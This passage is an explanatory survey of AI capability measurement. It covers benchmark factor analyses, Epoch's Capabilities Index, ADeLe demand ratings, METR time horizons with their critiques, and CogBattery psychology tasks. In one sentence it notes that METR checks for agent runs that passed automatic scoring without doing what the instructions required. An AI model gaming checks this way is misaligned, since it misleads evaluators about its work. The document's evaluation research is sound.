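Early studies disagreed about how much of the variation in AI models' scores a single factor could explain. Kearns reviews three of them, all of which used models that are now old. In 2023, Ryan Burnell, a cognitive scientist, and three co-authors found three factors behind scores on 34 tasks and named them comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as they had expected with only 29 AI models. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried to explain the scores of a much larger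 sample of models with the human abilities in Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but could not get an acceptable fit. A general factor plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge fitted better, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. The same year, Ruan and colleagues found that one component captured about 80% of the variation among 77 models on seven benchmarks. They kept three components and used them to predict how larger models would do on complex tasks.

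The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over whether there are three factors or one partly to the choice of tests. A factor analysis can find only the abilities that its tests cover, and psychologists spent decades assembling a wide enough range of tests for people. Later studies of language models have mostly found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the leading factor explained almost 70%, but up to three factors passed the comparison with random data. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because each depends on which models and benchmarks the researchers included.

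Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captured about half of the variation in the data behind the index. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, so models that did well on one tended to do well on all. A second component was just large enough to distinguish from chance. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model uses a computer or acts as an agent, and negative weights to video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, which explains the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

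On its own this is weak evidence of a second ability. Principal component analysis needs a complete table, so Epoch filled the empty cells with values based on the most similar models, and the result may depend partly on how it filled them. But the pattern also appears in a different calculation. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates a model's ability from its scores in one field alone, such as mathematics. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry reported in May 2026 that Claude models did better on software engineering than their general ECI would suggest and worse on mathematics, though the gap in mathematics had narrowed in recent versions. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite profile,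 with 170 for mathematics, 164 for software engineering and 166 overall. These estimates share many benchmark results with the general index, so they are not an independent test, but they show that the difference has continued in newer models.

The cause of the large first component is harder to determine. Epoch contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves performance on everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Either would make benchmark scores rise together. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the contingent explanation is right, a high general score is weak evidence that a model will succeed at a kind of task no developer has worked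 on.

### Whether the general factor is really model size

A third possibility is that the general factor mostly reflects model size. Language models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, tend to do better on almost everything. No equivalent measurement predicts people's test results so well, and the methods psychologists designed for people don't account for one. Kearns suspects that factor analysis therefore detects size, which researchers then label as an ability. In Burnell's study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. On the tasks adapted from psychology in *CogBattery* (2026), the first component explained 39% of the variation and correlated at 0.80 with the same measure of size.

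Kearns tested his suspicion using the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that ranges from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. Model size explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, treats size as an influence on abilities rather than as an ability. For each AI model, it estimates

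$$\text{ability}_k = w_k \log(\text{size}) + \text{residual}_k$$

where $w_k$ is how strongly size affects ability $k$, and the residual allows two models of the same size to differ. The abilities then determine the scores, with separate errors for each task. Kearns also made the relation between ability and score logistic instead of linear, for the same reason that item response theory does, since a score can't go above 100% or, on average, much below the rate for guessing.

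With both changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as a combination of reasoning steps and common sense, and the third as keeping track of several things over many steps. The first ability appears in relatively small models, while the third appears mainly in the largest. He concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by model size.

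His own results don't support that conclusion very well. He also fitted a version with the logistic relation but without size, and it split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. This means the logistic relation broke up the dominant factor, not the information about size. Size also doesn't explain all of the agreement between tasks, because their average correlation was still 0.48 after he adjusted for size, down from 0.64.

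The measures of fit are also mixed. Among the logistic versions, the one that includes size did slightly worse on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect (0.978 against 0.984). It did better on two criteria that balance fit against the number of parameters in the statistical model, including the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better (218,743 against 222,038). Those two results are good evidence that size helps to account for the scores, but they aren't evidence against a general ability behind the remaining agreement between tasks.

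Kearns then tested how well his method predicts scores. He left out one group of tasks at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He used the 80% of models that did worst on the omitted tasks to learn how those abilities related to scores on them. He then predicted the scores of the best 20%, which imitates forecasting how stronger models will do. The average squared error, on a logistic scale, was 1.156 for his method, 1.473 for the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use, and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone.

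His method had a lower error than principal components on 12 of the 19 groups of tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 70% of the gap between their averages came from a single group, in which a model has to work out when someone could have visited a place. Model size was a much worse predictor. Kearns argues that the first principal component is also a stand-in for size, yet the method built on it had less than half the error of size itself, so the components must contain a good deal of information about models that size does not.

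Size is probably one cause of the general factor, since it raises performance on many tasks at once, but it is not the whole explanation. The method is also limited in practice because it requires the number of parameters, which developers of leading commercial models often keep secret.

### An index with four abilities

A single measure of ability fits the scores less well when the comparison includes people. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of postgraduate science questions. Many language models do well on GPQA but poorly on ARC-AGI. If both benchmarks follow the same formula, no single ranking of ability can put people above these models on one and below them on the other.

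In late summer 2026, researchers outside Epoch extended the index to deal with this. Their version gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one, and every benchmark four loadings, which determine how much each ability counts towards the score on that benchmark. It adds up the weighted abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The test-takers include AI models and groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests).

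Estimating four abilities requires much more data than estimating one, but only 6% of the table contained a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Many combinations of abilities and loadings could explain these scores equally well, so the scores alone did not determine the axes. When the researchers repeated the calculation, they got two different sets of axes.

They obtained a consistent set of axes only by adding two assumptions. The first was that experts are at least as good as skilled non-specialists on every axis, with similar rules for some of the other human groups. The runs still disagreed when only this assumption was added. The second was that each new release in a family of models is likely to improve on the last, although the data could outweigh this. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they make the axes, and the positions of models with few results, depend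 partly on the researchers' expectations. The legacy QA axis is an extreme case, because the benchmarks that define it most clearly had no results for models released after mid-2024.

Even with both assumptions, the ten final runs split six to four on where to place the human groups, mainly on the agentic axis. In six runs, the best models were just reaching the level of a skilled non-specialist on agentic tasks in August 2026, and would pass committees of experts by mid-2027 if the trend continued. In the other four, they would soon pass every human group. The runs also disagreed about puzzles, with six placing the best models above average adults in fluid intelligence and four placing them below. Both versions fit the scores equally well, so choosing between them would require more human results. The number of runs that settle on a solution can depend on where the computer starts its search,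 so six out of ten runs should not be read as a 60% probability.

The four-axis version still predicted scores left out of the fit far better than the one-ability version did, and the leading models' positions relative to one another barely changed between the two groups of runs. The evidence for more than one ability is therefore stronger than the evidence about how any particular model compares with people.

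### What a comparison with other models leaves out

The axes and factors in all these methods come from differences between models. If every model in a table can spell perfectly, spelling scores don't vary, so no factor for spelling will appear. The same is true of an ability that all the models lack. A single general factor therefore means that the models in the table differ mostly along one dimension, not that a model has only one ability.

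Adding models can change that line. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 25, 45, 55 and 75 in coding. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.99, and one component accounts for more than 99% of the variation. If we add two specialized models, one scoring 90 in mathematics and 20 in coding and the other the reverse, the correlation falls to −0.20. The original four models have not changed, but the largest component now contrasts mathematics with coding and accounts for only about 60% of the variation.

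Real tables are sensitive to this too. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and benchmarks from different fields agreed almost as much as those from the same field, but it warns that the range of release dates affects these figures. A table that includes both GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025 will show strong agreement, since almost any benchmark ranks the newer model higher. Benchmarks may disagree much more about models released within a few months of each other. A large general factor across seven years of models is therefore a poor guide to whether one ability separates this month's leading models, which is what someone choosing between them needs to know. Developers also tend to release only models that did well in their own tests, as Kearns notes, so the available models don't represent all those that could exist.

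A model's ECI can also change when its own results do not, because Epoch fits all the data together. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that new models and benchmarks may shift existing scores slightly, just as a change in B's result moved C in the three-model example. A specialised model may have a low ECI even if it is excellent in its own field.

The scale also doesn't show how hard tasks are for people. Epoch AI explains that the index reflects how difficult tasks are for AI models on average, so a puzzle most adults find easy can count as hard. The domain-specific versions can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch scales each version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Researchers also dispute whether a ten-point gap represents the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale.

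A model with an ECI of 150 is level with GPT-5, and the formula can convert that ECI into an expected score on any benchmark in the table. But a law firm can't use the ECI to predict whether the model can compare two contracts unless a benchmark in the table resembles that task. Making that prediction from an ability estimate requires a description of what the task demands. Researchers can also use such descriptions to estimate one model's ability from its own results alone.

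## Estimating one model's ability from how demanding the tasks are

Item response theory estimates how hard a benchmark is from the results of all the models that took it, so one model's ability estimate depends partly on the others. Evaluators can avoid this if they can measure each item's difficulty another way. A high jumper's results at 1.60, 1.70 and 1.80 metres show how high she can jump even if nobody else competes, because a tape measure gives the height of the bar. For AI models, researchers have tried measuring difficulty with written rubrics that rate what an item demands, and with the time a skilled person needs to complete a task.

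### Rating the demands of an item

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a preprint later published in *Nature*, introduced a rubric method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". A demand level is a rating of how much of a given ability an item requires.

ADeLe has 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge, from everyday life to the natural sciences. The other two cover features that make an item harder without requiring more skill or knowledge. "Atypicality" is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. It matters because a model may answer a familiar item from memory. "Volume" reflects how long a competent person would need to complete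 the item. It adds difficulty because, for example, getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, even though none of them requires better arithmetic.

Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three sample items per level. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. This puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

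The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 text items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 demand ratings. They then ran 15 language models on the items. The weakest, Babbage-002, got 10% of them right, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, got 84%.

To estimate a model's knowledge of the natural sciences, they can't use every item that involves science, because a model may fail an item with level 2 chemistry and level 5 logic only because of the logic. At each level of science, they therefore keep only the items on which no other demand has a higher rating. An item rated 4 for science and 3 for logic stays in if no other demand exceeds 4. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve, using the same formula as Epoch's index with the demand level in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The model's ability is the level at which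 it succeeds half the time.

For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, about 3,785 of the 16,108 items passed this filter. None were at level 0 or 1, because some other demand was always higher. The model got 62% of them right, and its curve crossed 50% at a level of 4.3, so its ability in natural science is 4.3. It can still get items below that level wrong. If the slope were 1, for example, the formula would give it a 91% chance of answering correctly at level 2, 79% at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5.

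The ability estimate of 4.3 is more stable than the average score of 62%. If someone put 500 copies of each of the 699 level 5 items into the test, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at level 5, the curve and the ability estimate would stay the same. Benchmark makers can therefore change a model's average by changing the mix of easy and hard items, without changing its ability estimate. The estimate still depends on which items are at each level. If a new set of level 5 science questions were harder than the existing 699 in some way that the rubrics miss, the model's estimated ability would fall.

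The calculation doesn't use other models' results, so a new release can't change Llama's 4.3 as it could change a model's place on Epoch's index. The drawback is that the difficulty ratings may be wrong for AI models. ADeLe rates difficulty with a rubric, so an item rated as demanding may be easy for a language model, whereas in item response theory a hard item is by definition one that the models in the table tend to fail. The slope of the curve gives some indication of how well a rating matches the difficulty for models. Success fell steeply as the demand for attention rose, so that rating is a good guide to which items a model will fail. The curves for knowledge of the social sciences were flatter, so a high rating there is a weaker sign that a model will fail.

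Zhou and colleagues also compared the models across all 18 abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to write out a chain of thought did better on logic and quantities, as one would expect, but also on picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for other minds came from only about 300 items, and the researchers advise caution about it.

### What the ratings show about benchmarks

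The ratings describe a benchmark before any model has taken it. Zhou and colleagues use them to look for two faults, which roughly match the two ways Messick says a test can go wrong. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its items cover too narrow a range of the ability it is meant to measure, and it lacks specificity if they also demand a good deal of something else.

TimeQA and TimeDial, two benchmarks of reasoning about time, lack sensitivity because their demands are low throughout. They can't separate a model that reasons well about time from one that reasons very well. A set of civil service examination questions, which its makers present as a test of logical reasoning, lacks specificity because its items make considerable demands on almost every ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. The reasoning section of LiveBench, which should cover only logical and spatial reasoning,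 has a similar problem.

The 20 benchmarks barely test spatial reasoning or an understanding of other minds. Most have no items that require either, so a high average across all of them would be very weak evidence that a model has these abilities.

These profiles are a practical way to get the content evidence that most benchmark papers lack, because applying the rubrics to a new benchmark takes only a language model and some computing time. But a profile shows what abilities items appear to require, and a model may be able to answer without using them. Logic puzzles will get a high rating for logic even if their answers are in the model's training data. The atypicality rating is supposed to catch such cases, but GPT-4o can only judge whether an item looks familiar, since it has no access to other developers' training data.

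### How well the ratings predict success

The researchers tested the ratings by using them to predict which items each of the 15 models would get right. For each model, they trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on the 19 ratings and the model's past results. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question instead. One was a random forest based on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a small Llama model further trained for this task.

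The test had three versions. For familiar tasks, the predictor's training data included other items from the same tasks. For new tasks and new benchmarks, the training data excluded the whole task or the whole benchmark. The table gives the average AUROC, with more weight on the more accurate models. Predicting a model's average score for every item would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Retrained Llama |
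|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predict success no better than the retrained Llama, but they need much less computation once someone has rated the items. Training took 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the retrained Llama. The ratings predict better on new tasks, and their advantage grows on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings do no better than guessing. The ratings also gave better-calibrated probabilities of success, which on new benchmarks were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the retrained Llama.

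With an AUROC of 0.747, the predictor will wrongly rank an item the model got wrong above one it got right about a quarter of the time. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.826. For o1, the best model in the study, it was 0.710, down from 0.853 on familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard items, which leaves the predictor with few failures to train on.

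That matters more now than when they did the study, because all 15 models are old. The best model in November 2026 scored about 30 points higher than o1 on Epoch's index and would probably get nearly all of these items right, so the battery would need harder items to be much use for measuring current models. The researchers suggest adding a second rubric for each demand, running from 5 to 10+, for items that the first rubric places at its top level.

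These results are only indirect evidence that the 18 abilities are real and separate. The random forest learned directly from each model's successes and failures and didn't use ability scores such as Llama's 4.3, so its success shows that the ratings contain useful information about the items. Six of the ratings predicted success almost as well as all 19, which fits the finding from other methods that a few dimensions account for most of the differences in benchmark results.

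### Where the ability estimates are weakest

Items that are high on one demand tend to be high on others, which makes it hard to tell which demand caused a failure. Ratings for abstraction, for example, correlate above 0.8 with those for two other demands. The filter removes items on which another demand is higher but keeps ties. An item with both logic and abstraction at level 4 can therefore count towards both abilities, and failing it lowers a model's estimates for both. Zhou and colleagues point out that even a correlation of 0.8 leaves some items that are high on one demand and low on the other. A battery with more of these items would separate the abilities better.

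Because of this overlap, the paper goes too far in calling its explanations "causal". In the example the paper gives, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, and should fail because its second ability is too low. The prediction is sensible, but it is based on comparing different items, and items that demand more logic also tend to be longer and more unusual. To show that logic was the cause, a researcher would have to change only the logic in an item and see whether the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

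Using GPT-4o as the rater raises another concern. Five people rated a sample of items, and their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. The five then agreed on a joint rating, which the researchers compared with GPT-4o's. The average result was 0.86, but the preprint calls this an agreement index in one place and a rank correlation in another. This matters because a rank correlation would be perfect even if GPT-4o rated every item one level too high, which would make every ability estimate one level too high as well.

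GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models under test, but there is no clear sign that its ratings reflect which tasks are difficult for GPT-4o itself. It was the most predictable model on familiar tasks, both with its own ratings and when the researchers used word embeddings or the retrained Llama, neither of which involved those ratings. The hardest items are a more likely problem, because GPT-4o got 29% of the battery wrong, and a rater that can't solve a problem may misjudge what solving it takes.

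Estimates above level 5 depend heavily on an assumption. The rubrics stop at 5+, but some models succeed on more than half of the items there, so their curves cross 50% beyond the data. To make the curve come down, the researchers add an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and give it half of the total weight in the fit. Suppose a model gets 80% at levels 3, 4 and 5. Its results put no upper limit on its ability, so only the artificial point determines where the curve crosses 50%. An ability estimate of 4.3 is better supported than an estimate of 7 because it falls within the tested levels.

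### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how demanding a task is by how long it takes a skilled person, instead of using a rubric. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

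METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the calculation worked before an update in November 2026. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and staff look for runs in which it passed the automatic scoring without doing what the instructions required.

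METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with task length on a logarithmic scale:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, and $\alpha$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is nearly the same formula as Epoch's, except that METR knows the difficulty of each task and has to estimate only the agent's horizon and slope. If an agent has a horizon of two hours and $\alpha$ is 0.6, it should succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 24 minutes, so someone who needs dependable results should expect much less than the two-hour horizon suggests.

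A 50% success rate can mean that a model succeeds half the time on each task, or that it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For most tasks of this length, the uncertainty is therefore about whether GPT-5 always succeeds or always fails, and trying again would not help.

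### The November 2026 results

On METR's first set of tasks, the best models' time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The tasks soon began to get too easy for newer models. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Even so, by March too few hard tasks were left. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but METR's Ajeya Cotra pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

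For its November update, METR added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

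Performance on work that requires judgment is improving too, but from a lower level. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure therefore applies to tasks whose results software can check, and it would be wrong to assume that it also holds for tasks such as planning a research project.

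### Objections to the time horizon

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than hired testers on tasks from maintaining METR's code. The testers first had to learn the codebase. METR accepts this and compares its testers to new employees or freelancers, so a "two-hour task" might take someone who knows the project much less time.

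*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up. Accounting for the failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because doubling all the human times would double every model's horizon and leave the ratio between any two models the same.

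ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to better testers. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they really are, and METR would be underestimating how fast horizons are growing. Apart from that possibility, the trend is more reliable than any individual horizon.

Another objection is to METR's assumption that multiplying a task's length by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a flexible curve instead of the straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are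 tenfold increases. This mainly affects the older part of the trend, since the best models passed the 30-minute mark long ago.

The shape of the curve can also produce odd results for a single model. Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its time horizon by about 25%. This happens because the curve has one slope for tasks of every length. Failures on short tasks make the curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a model's horizon may also rise a good deal if the model gets a few of the longest tasks right by luck or overfitting. In both cases, the model's success on tasks near its horizon has not changed. For a decision about one model, its success rates on tasks of a given length would be a better guide than the fitted horizon.

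Length also combines several kinds of difficulty. A task may be long because it has many steps, or because it requires an idea that takes people a long time to find. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that we can expect people to stay reliable over long tasks only when the length comes from repetition. METR excludes the simplest cases of repetition by not counting a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. But human time can't measure a task's difficulty when most people would never succeed at it. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity, a question with no obvious answer in hours.

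Critics also say that horizons on METR's tasks exaggerate what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compares them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that estimates at 80% success are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He extrapolated these estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR's scale, so the extrapolation may account for part of the gap. METR itself says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software runs a set of checks.

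### Whether any capability scale has equal units

Time horizons rise along a steep exponential curve, while the Epoch Capabilities Index rises roughly in a straight line, so people draw very different conclusions from the two charts about how fast AI is improving. Lewis argues that neither conclusion is right, because both charts show essentially the same progress on differently stretched scales, and nobody knows which scale is correct.

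Comparing the sizes of two improvements requires a scale on which every step is the same size. Celsius is such a scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Saying that something has doubled also requires a true zero. A test score has both as a count of right answers but not as a measure of ability, so someone who gets six questions right isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

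Epoch's formula doesn't solve this, because its logistic curve determines how large each step is. On that curve, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes twice as large an increase in ability as going from 50% to 60%. On a straight line, the two increases would be equal. Lewis points out that when Epoch's researchers tried a straight line with limits at the top and bottom, it fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve, so we can't tell from the data which spacing is right. He concedes that the choice makes little difference to the overall picture. He worries more that the benchmarks keep changing along with the models, so a change in the trend could come from either.

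Time horizons have a real zero and a real unit, but he argues that hours are not units of capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be greater than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 8.2 to get from one minute to 293. He prefers the logarithmic scale because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. A child who hasn't memorised the multiplication table may take many times longer than an adult to work out 7 × 8, but few people would say the adult is that many times better at mathematics.

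Epoch's index and METR's horizons both began rising faster in 2024, and Epoch treats this agreement as evidence that progress really did accelerate. Lewis answers that both measures began to rely on harder, multi-step tasks at about the time reasoning models arrived. If small differences in ability produce larger differences in success on such tasks, steady progress would look like acceleration on both measures. He admits that his evidence is far from conclusive, and it is also consistent with a real acceleration.

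Choosing the items carefully can also produce equal units. If every item in a test has the same slope, a given increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every item, easy or hard. Psychologists call this a Rasch model. Lewis accepts that its units are equal, but only as units of success on test questions. It remains unclear how that relates to being good at mathematics.

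Claims about the economic value of longer time horizons should be tested against economic results. A defender of METR could reasonably make such a claim, whatever the relation between hours and intelligence, because employers pay for labour by the hour, so an agent that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. Lewis notes that as horizons grew from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's own studies of software engineers found effects on their productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats about the gain. The fivefold growth in horizons evidently didn't make engineers five times as productive.

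He is more hopeful about the long run. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that let them work out which readings to correct. A theory of what makes tasks hard for AI models could let researchers correct capability scales in the same way, but no such theory exists yet.

His argument is a convincing warning about statements such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "this release was twice the step of the last one", but it is a much weaker objection to claims about what one model can do. Suppose someone relabelled ADeLe's levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and stretched the curves to match. Llama's ability in natural science would change from 4.3 to about 18.5, but its predicted chance of success on every item and its rank among the 15 models would stay the same. For the same reason,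 success rates can't support Zhou and colleagues' description of ability scores as values on a ratio scale, where an ability of 4 would be twice an ability of 2. That description would need separate evidence that the steps between levels are equal and that level 0 is a true zero.

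## Experiments adapted from cognitive psychology

Cognitive psychologists have long designed experiments that change one feature of a task and keep the rest the same. Researchers can rewrite many of these experiments as text for a language model.

In the Stroop task, a well-known example, people see a colour word, such as "green", in coloured ink and have to name the ink colour. The word and the ink agree in the congruent condition and conflict in the incongruent condition. Everything else is the same, so if people make more errors in the incongruent condition, the conflict is the likely cause. The experimenter predicts this difference beforehand and uses controls to rule out simpler explanations. For instance, if red ink is equally common in both conditions, a habit of answering "red" can't produce the difference.

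An experiment like this can measure a single model because it compares the model's results in one condition with its results in another. It doesn't require other models' scores or ratings of each item's difficulty.

*CogBattery* tested 54 open-weight models on 13 tasks from psychology, including a Stroop task in which a written label gives the colour instead of ink. The models' average accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour agreed to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. When word and colour conflicted, the models answered with the word 37.6% of the time, which accounts for about 84% of their errors. People did so 4.2% of the time.

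A large Stroop effect could mean that a model has trouble ignoring the word, or simply that it isn't following the instruction to ignore it. A model that misread the instructions and always gave the word would score 100% in the congruent condition, where the word is the right answer, and 0% in the incongruent one. High accuracy in the congruent condition therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations. The effect was much smaller in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, whose errors rose by only 4 points more than people's, with an interval that included zero.

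### What the 2-back task reveals

In the 2-back task, letters appear one at a time, and the test-taker says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Suppose the first two letters are K and T. If the third is K, it is a target, and the right answer is "match". If it is another T, it is a lure, because it matches a recent letter in the wrong place. An R would be an ordinary non-target. The three kinds of letter can distinguish a model that does the task from one that does something simpler:

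| How the model answers | Target (K, T, K) | Lure (K, T, T) | Ordinary non-target (K, T, R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the letter with the one two places earlier | match | no match | no match |
| Compares it with the one just before | no match | match | no match |
| Says "match" to any recent letter | match | match | no match |
| Always says "match" | match | match | match |

In *CogBattery*, the models said "match" to 32.8% of ordinary non-targets, compared with 7.1% for people. The models also barely distinguished targets from lures, saying "match" to targets only 4.8 percentage points more often, compared with 36.7 points for people. But both people and models said "match" more often to lures than to ordinary non-targets, so a researcher who checked only for that difference would have concluded that the models behave like people.

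Comparing each letter with the wrong earlier one could explain the models' trouble with lures, but not their false alarms on ordinary non-targets. A tendency to answer "match" would explain both. Sixteen models gave the same answer almost every time, but the other models' false-alarm rate was still 23.8 points higher than people's.

The averages hide large differences between models. Thirty-two of the 54 passed a minimal check, which required significantly more "match" answers to targets than to non-targets. Of those, 19 had a balanced accuracy below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Only three models reached 80%, and they were the only ones in the study that wrote out a chain of thought before answering. One of them has just 4 billion parameters. The nine largest models all answered directly, and their false-alarm rate exceeded people's by an average of 35 points (interval 10 to 64). These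 results are good evidence of how the models perform when they must answer at once, but weak evidence that they would fail if they could reason first.

### The other tasks in CogBattery

The tasks come from research on working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory (memory for events), social reasoning and metacognition (judging one's own thinking). No group of people has taken all 13 tasks, so *CogBattery* compares the models with human data from each task's source study, mostly individual participants' records. Each model gave one answer per step at a temperature of zero. The table shows the main measure for 12 of the tasks.

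| Task | Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span | Accuracy repeating digits forwards, minus accuracy backwards | 4.7 points | 41.9 points |
| 2-back | False alarms on ordinary non-targets | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Operation span | Letters recalled correctly after checking equations | 76.3% | 58.2% |
| Stroop | Increase in errors when word and colour conflict | 5.1 points | 37.1 points |
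| Flanker | Increase in errors when surrounding arrows conflict with the middle one | 5.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Go/no-go | Responses to a colour that requires none | 21.4% | 25.4% |
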